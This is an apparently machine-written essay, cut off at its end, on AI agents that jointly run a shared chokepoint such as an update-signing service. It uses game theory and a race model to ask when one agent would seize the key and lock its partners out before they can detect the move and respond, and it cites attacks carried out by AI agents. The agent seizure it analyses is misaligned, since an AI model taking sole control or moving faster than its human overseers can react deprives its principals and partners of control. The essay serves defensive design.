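# Preemptive seizure of shared chokepoints by AI partners: when it pays and how to design against it

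## What a shared chokepoint is and why its holders might race to take it

A chokepoint is an asset that many parties depend on and cannot quickly replace, so whoever controls it can withhold something they need. Straits, pipelines and railway junctions are familiar examples, and software has chokepoints too. When several AI agents with different owners run such an asset together, each has to consider that another might take it over. Political scientists have studied the same problem among states since the early Cold War and have produced most of the usable theory.

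Suppose two companies sell devices that run the same software and share a service for signing updates. A device installs an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, a piece of data that nobody can produce without a secret key. Each company has an AI agent, A or B, working on the service. The agents check and sign updates, repair the servers, and receive equal shares of the service's value. Later a third company joins with its own agent, C, and each share falls from a half to a third. Any of the agents could try to lock out the others by cancelling their access and moving the key to a machine it alone controls. This takes minutes, but recovering the service takes hours or days, partly because the obvious way to give millions of devices a replacement key is to send them an update, which must itself be signed.

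A, B and C are partners, meaning AI agents that jointly hold the chokepoint while each acts for its own principal, the person or organisation whose aims it serves. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) similarly defines a multi-agent system as a network of agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and can pursue their own objectives or those of principals. The private information causes much of the trouble, since B cannot read A's instructions. A seizure occurs when one partner or a group of partners takes sole control of the chokepoint, breaking the agreement. It differs from an ordinary break-in because a partner already has legitimate access.

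A partner seizes a chokepoint preemptively to forestall an attack it thinks is imminent, and preventively to forestall a later loss of power. For example, if A sees in the log that B has started cancelling credentials, and cuts B off before B gets to A's account, the seizure is preemptive. Now suppose B is doing nothing wrong, but A has learned that B's principal will take over the server hardware next spring, after which A could not resist a lockout. If A seizes the key this week, the seizure is preventive. An alarm that shows what B is really doing now might stop the preemptive seizure, but it would not stop the preventive one, because A is worried about what B could do after the takeover.

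The distinction is hard to apply in practice. The political scientist Robert Jervis recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but also thought that a government that regarded war as inevitable would be foolish to let the enemy choose the moment. Attackers also have a motive to claim afterwards that an enemy attack was imminent. At Nuremberg, the German defence argued that the invasion of Norway in 1940 had forestalled an Allied landing, but the tribunal found that no landing had been imminent.

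### Seizing for gain and seizing for fear

A partner may seize a chokepoint because sole control is better than sharing, or because it expects to lose its share otherwise. The two games below show these motives separately. In both tables, each agent either keeps sharing or tries to seize. Each cell gives the agents' rankings of that outcome, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's first.

The prisoner's dilemma:

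| | B shares | B tries to seize |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A tries to seize** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B shares, A does better by seizing (rank 1 instead of 2). If B tries to seize, A still does better by trying to seize (rank 3 instead of 4). B faces the same ranks, so both try to seize and end up in a contest that each likes less than sharing. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game, now called the prisoner's dilemma, and in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

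The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but if a hare runs past, one of them may go after it.

| | B shares | B tries to seize |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A tries to seize** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Here everyone's first choice is for both to share. If A is confident that B will share, A shares too, and neither has any reason to change. But if A expects B to seize, A does better to seize as well (3 instead of 4). Once both are seizing, neither gains by being the only one to switch back, even though both would prefer to share. For a software agent, fear means only that it considers another agent's seizure likely enough to change its own best move.

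In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notation, R is the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, P the payoff when both defect, and S the payoff for being exploited. The prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S, and the stag hunt has R > T > P > S. They differ only in whether sole possession (T) beats sharing (R). A partner with the prisoner's dilemma ranking is a sure attacker, which gains by seizing no matter what the others do. A partner with the stag hunt ranking is a security-seeker, which prefers sharing but would seize if it expected another to.

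An agent may rank sharing first because sole control can have drawbacks. In the signing service, customers may leave once a single company can block their updates, or courts may undo the gain. Jervis lists similar reasons why a state may leave its neighbour's land alone: the territory may be expensive to garrison, or may lack anything the state wants. B can see A's commands but not A's ranking, and the commands would be identical whether A seized control out of greed or fear. B's best reply depends on that ranking, because reassurance can work on a frightened partner but not on one that would attack anyway. On Jervis's reading, Britain in the 1930s treated Hitler as a statesman with limited grievances and conciliated him, with ruinous results. The opposite mistake, confronting an insecure state as if it were an aggressor, creates needless conflict.

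A partner can set off a race without being certain to attack. It is enough that B cannot rule out an attack by A, and that A knows this. Thomas Schelling called this loop the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. With C in the service, each agent has two others to trust and must also consider that they might act together. Jervis doubts that coalitions formed for conquest hold together well, because the winners expect to quarrel over the gains. If A and B locked out C, each would be sharing the key with a partner that had just helped break an agreement.

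Sharing is A's best move only if A is sure enough of B, and how sure it must be depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Ranking the payoffs leaves out their sizes, which the numerical test for seizure will need. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that Rousseau's story does not specify how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. The loss from being exploited is especially important. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions. Similarly, a company can let its agent be trusting if it could survive a week without updates, but not if its devices need an urgent security fix.

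Repetition often makes cooperation possible in these games. If two players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can retaliate later for a betrayal, so defecting is no longer the only rational choice, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Jervis adds that states keep the peace partly by splitting large bargains into small ones, so that any single cheat gains little. The holders of a shared chokepoint also make many small exchanges through day-to-day signing, but a successful lockout ends those exchanges and puts the whole asset at stake in one move.

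If a contest over the key could wreck the service for everybody, both agents may consider it the worst outcome, worse even than being shut out. Jervis identifies this as the game of Chicken, where a player who believes the other will defect has to give way. High damage therefore does not protect a chokepoint by itself, because while it deters A from starting a contest, it may also lead A to expect that B will not resist once A has taken the key.

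### Jervis's two variables

Jervis's article starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. He argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether offensive preparations look different from defensive ones. Combining these two variables gives four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
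|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but everyone's security needs may be compatible |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take something compared with how hard it is to keep it. Jervis divides it into cost, meaning how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and timing, meaning whether it is better to strike first or absorb an attack with the forces already in place. Cost mostly drives arms races, while timing decides whether a crisis becomes a war. Timing matters far more in the signing service because the partners already have the access they would use.

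Jervis notes that when an attacker can put up strong defences quickly, those defences help him hold what he has taken, which is why Britain and France found it so hard to push Germany out of France in the First World War. The same applies to the service A and B share. While they share it, both are inside its defences. Once A alone has the key, the defences that kept strangers out also keep B out. The service is therefore easier to take than to retake, and better locks can widen that gap. Jervis also notes that owners of weapons that are vulnerable before use are under pressure to use them early. A partner's power to cancel the others' access is similarly vulnerable, since a partner that has lost its own access cannot cancel anyone's.

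Beliefs about the balance between attack and defense matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, most European decision-makers thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were. The 1950s case is the more worrying precedent for AI partners, because an agent that can read the service's code may notice a first-move advantage that the human operators have missed. Schroeder de Witt notes that it is still disputed whether attackers or defenders generally have the advantage in AI systems, so the balance has to be assessed for each system.

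Maintenance access makes it even harder to tell offence from defence in a jointly run system. Keeping a signing service running means replacing keys on a schedule, copying them to a backup site, restarting servers, and cancelling any credential that an intruder may have stolen. Each of these jobs can also help one partner lock the other out. A would use the same command to cut off B whether B was hijacked or honest, and a backup key that protects the service against a fire also lets its holder run the service alone.

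Jervis wrote about armies and missiles, so applying his work to software is an analogy, but he faced the same difficulty in telling offensive moves from defensive ones. He thinks the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga went too far in holding that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis considers fortifications and warning systems almost purely defensive, along with Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours', which complicated the logistics of invasion in either direction. Weapons that depend on surprise, he says, are almost always offensive. This point about surprise helps somewhat with the maintenance problem. A key replacement that A announces a day ahead is a poor way to lock anyone out, but the same replacement without notice could be either maintenance or a lockout. B may therefore learn much more from whether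 A gave notice than from the command itself.

Because lockouts are quick and maintenance is ambiguous, the signing service belongs in the doubly dangerous cell. Jervis says that no historical case fits this cell completely. Europe before 1914 comes closest, but his theory does not easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without war. Partners in this cell are therefore under strong pressure to strike first, but they won't necessarily do so.

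Later writers have also questioned the proposed ways out of the security dilemma. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes reassurance harder, because every state adopts defensive capabilities and only a large concession then reveals benign motives. He holds that states can show their motives safely only when offence and defence differ and the balance between them is neutral. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They find that welfare is U-shaped, meaning it is highest when defence has a large advantage, falls as offence gains, and then rises again. If anything similar holds among partners, making seizure slightly harder could leave them worse off, so a designer should aim for a large defensive margin or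 be able to explain why a small one helps. However, the model covers states buying arms, and agents that already have access have no equivalent spending to save.

### What speed changes

A fast seizure is more likely to succeed because if A can finish before B responds, B's ability to resist hardly matters. The first-strike advantage is how much more likely a partner is to win control by moving first rather than second. It grows as the time needed to seize the chokepoint shrinks relative to the time the others need to undo the seizure.

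Speed also leaves the others less time to learn what is happening. B sees an unannounced key replacement and wants to ask A about it, check it against the schedule, and perhaps wake a human. B can do all of that if a lockout takes two days, but if it takes four minutes, B must act on a suspicion or accept the risk. A knows this, so it has its own reason to worry about what B will do. Jervis illustrates the difference with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it had to react to disturbances that Britain could ignore. In his terms, a party that can survive being exploited can choose after the other has moved, while a vulnerable party has to choose at the same time.

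Either effect can occur without the other. If A attempts a lockout that takes thirty seconds and usually fails, B still has no time to check whether it is routine work. A takeover that goes unnoticed for a month may succeed almost every time. A better alarm would help B against the slow takeover but barely at all against the fast lockout.

Anyone designing or judging an arrangement like the signing service should therefore start by describing the asset, since a key that users can replace in an afternoon is not worth racing for. The next step is to estimate how long a seizure takes and how long the others need to detect it, respond and undo it. Those times go into the calculation of whether seizing is worthwhile for a sure attacker and for a security-seeker. The calculation assumes that partners follow their incentives, so it needs checking against how people and AI agents have behaved in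 comparable situations. The choice of design comes last, because a delay, an alarm and an extra approval each remove a different reason to seize.

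## Establishing what control of the asset confers

How much A would gain by taking the signing service depends on what the service's users could do without it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". Containment is essential because the actor keeps its leverage only while the others cannot leave.

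### Why networks grow hubs

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) developed the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They start from the observation that in many networks a few nodes, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest, even though nobody planned it. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, and a service is often worth more to each user the more users it has. More information also passes through a central node than through others, which attracts anyone who wants to learn from it. Once a hub exists, a better product isn't enough to displace it, because many users would have to move together.

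Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, which resembles a jointly held signing service. When First National City Bank of New York developed its own messaging system, other banks worried about depending on a competitor, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks avoided depending on one rival, but they all came to depend on SWIFT, which was still a chokepoint even though they owned it jointly.

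Hubs are not inevitable. Farrell and Newman argue against Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to have several hubs and to become more even as gaps filled in. Farrell and Newman's evidence is two histories, one of payment messaging and one of the internet, which they offer only as a test of plausibility. They also concede that the oil market is too diversified to have a single point of control. A designer can check whether a particular asset has a single point of control by counting the independent places where someone could sign an update that today's devices would accept. The invented service has only one such place.

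### Cutting users off and watching them

Farrell and Newman separate two powers that a state can gain from a hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, and the panopticon effect is the ability to see what passes through it. To use either, a state needs authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States could both watch SWIFT's users and cut them off, so long as its allies agreed. On the internet, it collected vast amounts of data from cables and American companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut other countries off.

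Every update passes through the signing service before customers receive it, so A and B can both already see which security flaw a company is about to repair. A would see little more by expelling B. But A can cut customers off only by removing B, because while both agents can sign, B will sign if A refuses to serve a customer.

A party with sole control of a signing key can also sign its own code, which every device will install. Neither effect covers this power. While B has access, it can spot such an update and warn customers or cancel the credential behind it, but after a lockout it may be unable to do either.

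Institutions also affect how much power control of the asset confers. If a court would quickly order A's company to sign for everyone, technical control would not let the company refuse for long.

### Gradual and sudden shifts of power

Partners can also agree to change who controls what. A might ask for more control because its company now brings in most of the customers. But whatever B concedes may help A demand more later. States face the same problem when asked to cede territory with military value, as Czechoslovakia was in the Munich crisis of 1938. B therefore seems to have reason to refuse the first concession and fight while it is still strong.

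The political scientist James Fearon showed in an unpublished 1996 paper that this does not follow. In his model, which Powell sets out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), two states divide a territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. An accepted division becomes the starting point for the next round. The more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win a fight.

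If that likelihood rises smoothly with territory, the two never fight. In each round, the proposer asks for a slice just small enough that what the other side still enjoys that round makes up for the strength it loses, which leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and fighting. The side that keeps conceding may end up with much less, but it would not have done better by fighting at any point.

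The result changes if the likelihood of winning jumps, for instance because the next slice contains a mountain pass. A state that gives up the pass will face a much stronger opponent in the next round, and the opponent cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its new position. The state may therefore fight to keep the pass, even though some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can lead to a fight, provided both sides care enough about the future.

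Powell objects that this depends on how Fearon counts the cost of fighting. Fearon's states pay a fixed cost once, which becomes negligible beside an endless stream of benefits. Powell instead lets a fight destroy a fraction d of the asset's value for good. Suppose A holds the pass and B will fight unless it gets it. Let p be A's chance of winning before it gives up the pass, and q its chance afterwards. By fighting now, A can expect p(1−d) of the asset's original value. If A gives way, it must from then on leave B at least what B could get by fighting, which is (1−q)(1−d), and it can keep the rest. When both sides are very patient, A does better to fight if

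p(1−d) > 1 − (1−q)(1−d), which rearranges to p − q > d/(1−d).

When a fight destroys a fifth of the value (d = 0.2), the threshold is 0.25. If giving up the pass would cut A's chance from 0.8 to 0.5, fighting is worth 0.64 to A and conceding is worth 0.60, so A fights. If its chance would fall only from 0.7 to 0.5, conceding is still worth 0.60 but fighting is worth 0.56, so A concedes. The threshold is about 0.11 when a fight destroys a tenth of the value. It is 1 when a fight destroys half, and no jump can exceed that.

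This threshold applies only when A, the side that has to give something up, also makes the offers. A then keeps what the two save by not fighting, which partly offsets its loss of strength. If B both wants more and makes the offers, B keeps the saving, and Powell finds that a jump of any size can again lead to a fight, however destructive the fight would be. A designer who does not know which partner will make the offers should not rely on the 0.25 threshold.

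In one version of the signing service, A and B each run twenty machines, and each machine has its own key and signs updates for a separate fortieth of the devices. If B hands over one machine, A can withhold updates from 21/40 of the devices instead of 20/40, and its chance of winning a later contest barely changes. The agents could therefore bargain over machines for years without either having a reason to fight.

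In the other version, one key covers every device. The partners have split it into four pieces, any three of which can produce a signature, and each agent holds two. Neither can sign alone, so each can block the other. If B hands over one piece, A can sign whatever it likes and B can no longer block it. B's chance of winning a contest might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. This drop of 0.4 is well above the threshold for d = 0.2, so B would rather fight than hand over the piece, even if B set the terms.

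Powell considers jumps of the required size less plausible for territory, where rivers and mountains are more likely to cause small ones. Large jumps are common in computer systems because designers set thresholds on purpose. A quorum, the minimum number of partners who must approve an action, determines where the jump occurs but does not remove it. A system that looks evenly divided can also contain a jump. If all forty machines take their configuration from one server, a partner that controls that server can control all forty. Designers can find such jumps by listing the combinations of machines, credentials and pieces of cryptographic keys that a partner could hold, and what it could do with each.

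### Why an indivisible key need not cause a fight

Partners who cannot divide a key can draw lots for it instead of fighting. Fearon argued in 1995 that indivisibility could in principle explain wars, though he doubted that it often did, and later scholars applied the idea to disputes over sacred places. Powell rejects this explanation by comparing a fight with a lottery. Suppose only one agent can have a service worth 1, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the value. On average, the fight is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both do better without dividing the key.

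If B loses the draw, it has nothing, while a fight would still be worth 0.32 to it, so it has a reason to break the agreement. A knows this, so it has less reason to make one. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer to conflict fails because someone will have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Taking turns has the same problem. If A is to hold the key this week and B next week, B has to rely on A's promise to hand it over when the week ends.

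Powell assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each agent believes it would win with probability 0.7, each values a fight at 0.56, and no draw can give them a combined 1.12. Partners that cannot inspect each other's plans may well disagree like this. A mistaken estimate would then cause the fight, and the same mistake could prevent a bargain even over an asset that is easy to divide.

### How leverage fades once a holder uses it

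Sole control is worth less if users will soon find a substitute. Farrell and Newman expect states pressured through a network to cut themselves off from it or reshape it. They report that after the United States shut the Chinese company ZTE out of global supply chains, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips.

China later used a chokepoint of its own, rare earths. These are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 China introduced export controls on seven of them, and in October it widened the controls considerably. After a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, it suspended the wider controls for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Exporters still need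 a licence for the original seven metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Chinese magnet exports reached 6,165 tonnes in September 2026, the highest monthly figure of the year, as foreign customers stockpiled before the January deadline. That figure comes from Polaris Market Research's *Rare Earth Permanent Magnets Market to Reach USD 39.23 Billion by 2034* (2026), a press release from a company that sells market forecasts. Some manufacturers were also cutting their use of the restricted metals.

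Governments paid for new supply. IT-Online's *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply* (2026) reports $7 billion in strategic investment by the American government, along with a stockpile, guaranteed minimum prices and a January 2027 deadline for removing Chinese magnets from military supply chains. A plant in Estonia with a capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year began commercial production in September 2026. Shanghai Metals Market's *Non-China Sintered NdFeB Capacity Map* estimates nominal capacity outside China at 13,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year and usable capacity at significantly less, partly because car makers have to certify the magnets and new production lines take time to reach full yield. China exported more than two fifths of that nominal annual capacity in September alone.

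About eighteen months after the first controls, buyers had gained some time but little independence. China still made over 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets in 2026, and the research company IDTechEx expects it to have 75 percent of capacity even in 2037, IT-Online reports. American capacity might reach 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2026, against demand of about 48,000, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to tighten requirements for origin of rare-earth magnets*. Both tonnage figures come from the trade site OilPrice, whose owner has a financial interest in a rare-earth company, but Shanghai Metals Market's plant-by-plant figures also add up to roughly 5,000 tonnes of American capacity.

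The controls did not cause all of this construction. One of the American factories began production in 2024, and the Estonian plant was ready for commissioning only five months after the April controls. IDTechEx warns that supply could outgrow demand, so some of the new capacity may not survive. If China then sold freely and cheaply, factories without state support might close, and China would regain some of its leverage.

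Replacing a signing service could be much faster than replacing a magnet industry. A device maker that has already stored a second trusted key in its devices can change services in an afternoon, but one that hasn't may have to recall the devices or repair them one by one. The holder of the first key can also obstruct the change by signing an update that deletes the second key, whereas China has no comparable control over a magnet factory in Estonia.

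Seizure is less attractive when customers can replace the service quickly. Suppose A takes over the service, earns a full month's income, and then loses a quarter of its remaining customers every month. In total, A earns four months of the service's former income, which a half share would earn in eight months. If A expects the partnership to last much longer than that, sharing pays better. Fast replacement can therefore turn a sure attacker into a security-seeker. It does less to deter a partner that already expects to be locked out, because a few months' income is better than none. It also does little to stop an agent that wants a single large ransom in the first week, or that needs to install its own code only once.

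### Questions to ask of an asset

- Who else could supply the same thing tomorrow? Count only suppliers that users' equipment would accept, and count two as one if they rely on the same key or server.
- What could a sole holder do that a partner cannot do already? Consider reading, refusing and issuing commands separately.
- Could a court, a regulator or a large customer force the holder to serve everyone, and how soon?
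- Does one more machine, credential or key piece sharply change who would win a contest? Estimate the size of the jump and how much of the asset's value a fight would destroy.
- If the partners drew lots or took turns, what would stop the loser from taking the asset anyway?
- How long would users need to leave, and could the holder prevent them? A drill in which customers actually switch to a spare key is better evidence than a written plan.

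## Measuring how fast the asset can be seized and how fast it can be won back

If A locked B out of the signing service, customers might need weeks to leave, but B would start trying to regain access as soon as it noticed. A's chance of keeping the key depends on how long the seizure takes and how long B takes to undo it. Both processes have several stages, and most published figures about attacks cover only one stage.

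| Stage | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | A begins to prepare | A can log in |
| Taking control | A makes its first move against B | A alone can sign |
| Detection | A makes its first move against B | An alarm reaches someone who can respond |
| Decision | The alarm arrives | B or its principal decides to act |
| Containment | B begins to act | A can no longer sign or cancel credentials |
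| Recovery | A has lost control | The partners share a working service again |

A partner already has access, so its seizure begins with taking control, and the time to seize is the average length of that stage. The time to contain is the average total time for detection, decision and containment. Both are measured from A's first move against B, so the two agents are in a race.

### How long attackers take

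In August 2026 an attacker used AI agents to break into organisations that ran PaperCut, a program schools and companies use to manage printers. PaperCut's maker issued emergency patches on 27 August, and four days later the attacker began working out how to exploit the flaws. GreyNoise, a company that sells data about malicious internet traffic, found that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. The next morning, hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security firm Blackpoint separately observed the same campaign, according to SC Media.

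The attacker spent part of those four hours building a practice network and testing the attack on it, where the later victims could not have noticed. A partner could likewise rehearse a lockout on a private copy of the signing service. B cannot respond to a rehearsal it never sees, so the time to seize should start at the first action B could detect.

Two public bodies, neither of which sells security products, have published comparable times for attacks using ARTEX, a freely available AI hacking tool. In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). The FBI reported in November 2026 that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to having privileged access in less than three hours, according to Legal 500's *FBI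 Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026).

The most widely quoted figure for the next stage is breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access to a system and their move to other machines on the same network (IBTimes UK, *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?*). CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, put the average for financially motivated criminals at 29 minutes in 2025, 65 percent faster than in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds. In 2018 the average was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* ("The speed of automated attacks is growing").

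Breakout time covers only part of a seizure, because an intruder that has reached a second computer may still be far from controlling the network. The average also leaves out attackers that never got past the first machine, since they have no breakout time. CrowdStrike profits when customers worry about fast attacks, but its chief executive, George Kurtz, has said that breakout time no longer reflects reality, and iXBT reports that the company is discussing what to replace it with.

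GreyNoise's figures come closer to measuring control. At 12 of the PaperCut victims, the attacker became a domain administrator, the highest level of authority over an organisation's network. GreyNoise puts the fastest of these takeovers at 5 minutes and the slowest at 144. These times cover only successful takeovers and apparently leave out pauses, since the attacker sometimes waited days after breaking in before trying to go further.

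Longer operations can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how long a seizure takes. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intrusion in which AI agents worked inside a company's network over ten hours. But the attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security, so the ten hours included work that had nothing to do with taking control. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and counts how many steps each model completes. Its scores help show where an attack stalls, but they don't measure how long the attack takes.

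A lockout of the signing service could be faster than most of these intrusions, because A already has working credentials and knows the system. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that insiders can do serious damage with relatively little technical skill for the same reason.

### How long defenders take

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer organisation that looks for security flaws and warns the owners of affected systems. On the evening of 21 September 2026, an attacker broke into its network through two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software. When an administrator logged in, an AI agent took over the session within 1.3 seconds and soon had full control of the server. DIVD and the security company Merlon later published a reconstruction, which the Dutch news site WATTBA summarised in *AI-agent kaapte binnen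 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026). According to the summary, the alarm went off after 15 minutes, but DIVD took 19 hours to act and another nine to close off all access.

iXBT gives 19 minutes for detection instead of 15, which makes little difference to a total of about 28 hours. WATTBA also says that the attacker was inside for about 26 hours, so the total could be off by an hour or two. The case list of DIVD CSIRT, the organisation's incident response team, shows that it opened a case on 22 September, which fits a delay that lasted overnight and into the next day.

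Deciding to act took about two thirds of that time. DIVD's 19 hours are a single example, and a volunteer organisation may respond more slowly than a company with staff on duty all night. Merlon knows of hardly any other complete public investigation of an attack by AI agents to compare it with. Slow decisions are also a problem in larger organisations. In The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, Philippa Cogswell of Palo Alto Networks describes security staff who must make critical decisions with incomplete evidence and suffer "decision paralysis". Legal 500 warns that specialist firms can run short of staff when many attacks happen at once, so outside help may also be slow to arrive.

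B would face a harder decision than DIVD did, because DIVD only had to establish that a stranger was in its network, while B has to establish that an authorized partner is doing something wrong. If B cuts A off by mistake, B itself will have locked its partner out of the shared asset.

How quickly B can carry out a decision depends partly on how the partners set up their credentials. iXBT cites a VentureBeat survey of 89 organisations that use or are testing AI agents. Organisations that gave each agent its own digital identity were almost twice as likely to say they could withdraw an agent's access within minutes. Where agents share credentials, blocking one may also block other systems and staff. The organisations estimated their own speed, and a drill might produce different results.

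Recovery takes even longer. DIVD switched off and rebuilt all the systems in its data centre, and it still listed the case as open on 13 December 2026, though the network may have been running again by then. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* points out that restarting a device does not prove that an attacker has lost access to it. The problem is especially awkward for the signing service because, even if B stops A from using the servers, every device has to stop trusting the key before the service is safe again if A has copied it.

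Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, found that organisations took a median of 43 days in 2026 to fully repair a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to iXBT. This measures how long a known weakness stays open, and an organisation can contain an intruder long before it finishes the repair. For the most dangerous flaws, the American cybersecurity agency CISA now gives federal agencies three days to fix them. If the partners discovered a way for one of them to lock out the others, Verizon's figure suggests that the temptation to use it could last for weeks.

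### Turning the times into a probability

A simple race model can turn these times into π, the probability that the partner who moves first gains the chokepoint and keeps it. This illustrative model leaves out a good deal. Let s be the average time to seize and c the average time to contain. Assume that the actual times are independent and exponentially distributed, so the chance of finishing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long the attempt has already lasted, and that whoever finishes first wins for good.

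In a very short interval of length Δ, A completes the seizure with probability Δ/s and B completes the containment with probability Δ/c. The race ends as soon as one of them finishes. The probability that A was the one to finish is A's share of the two rates:

π = (1/s) / (1/s + 1/c) = c / (s + c).

If a seizure takes half an hour on average and containment takes 28 hours, π is 28/28.5, or about 0.98. If B could contain a seizure in 6 minutes (0.1 hours), π would be 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

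The half hour is close to CrowdStrike's average breakout time, and the 28 hours come from DIVD. The figure of 0.98 therefore combines an average over many criminal attacks with the response of one volunteer organisation. This table shows how π changes if the half hour is wrong. Its shortest and longest times are the ones GreyNoise found for gaining full control.

| Time to seize | π if containment takes 28 hours | π if containment takes 6 minutes |
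|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.997 | 0.55 |
| 30 minutes | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 144 minutes | 0.92 | 0.04 |

Measuring the time to seize precisely matters little when B is slow to respond, because A is very likely to win at any time in the estimated range. But when B is fast, A's chance of winning varies across that range from better than even to almost none. A designer who has shortened containment to a few minutes therefore needs a much better estimate of how fast a partner could seize the asset.

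If B responded as DIVD did, it would have to shorten both decision and containment drastically to lower π much. A perfect alarm would save 15 minutes out of 28 hours and leave π at 0.98. Deciding instantly would save 19 hours, but the remaining nine would still give a π of 0.95. Even a team that met the security industry's 1-10-60 rule, which allows one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and sixty to remove it, would need 71 minutes in all. Against a half-hour seizure, that gives a π of 0.70.

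The formula depends only on the ratio of the two times. To keep π below 0.2, containment has to take less than a quarter of the time that the seizure takes. If A can complete a lockout in four minutes, B has less than a minute to detect it, decide and respond, which is too short to wake a human. The partners could automate the response, or they could slow the seizure, for instance by building in a waiting time before a change of control takes effect.

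The first-strike advantage depends on what happens when B stops A's seizure. If B then takes sole control, the partner that moves second wins control with probability 1 − π, and the advantage of moving first is 2π − 1. This is about 0.96 with a 28-hour response and about −0.67 with a 6-minute response, so in the second case A would do better to wait for B to attack. If stopping a seizure only restores sharing, the second mover never gains sole control, and the advantage is π.

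### Where the race model goes wrong

The assumption that the first to finish wins for good does not fit the DIVD case. The agent had full control of a server soon after the administrator logged in, so by the rules of the model DIVD had lost. About 28 hours later it had shut the attacker out. A better estimate multiplies the chance of winning the race by h, the chance of keeping control afterwards:

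π = h × c / (s + c).

If A has an even chance of keeping the service after seizing it (h = 0.5), a 28-hour response gives a π of 0.49 instead of 0.98. For the signing service, h would be high if A could use the key to block every recovery attempt. It would be low if customers had a spare key or a court could quickly order A's company to restore access.

Real times also vary less than the exponential distribution implies. If every seizure took exactly 30 minutes and every containment exactly 6, B would always win and π would be zero. In the model, A still wins one race in six, because some seizures finish unusually early and some responses run unusually late. A response with several necessary steps will rarely finish almost at once, but it may well run late if one person doesn't answer the phone.

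A can also influence B's response time by choosing when to strike. Lohn lists the choice of timing among the usual arguments that attackers have an advantage. If B's staff respond in 20 minutes during the day and six hours at night, A will strike at night, so the formula should use six hours rather than a weekly average, which would make the service look safer than it is.

### Whether attackers really have the advantage

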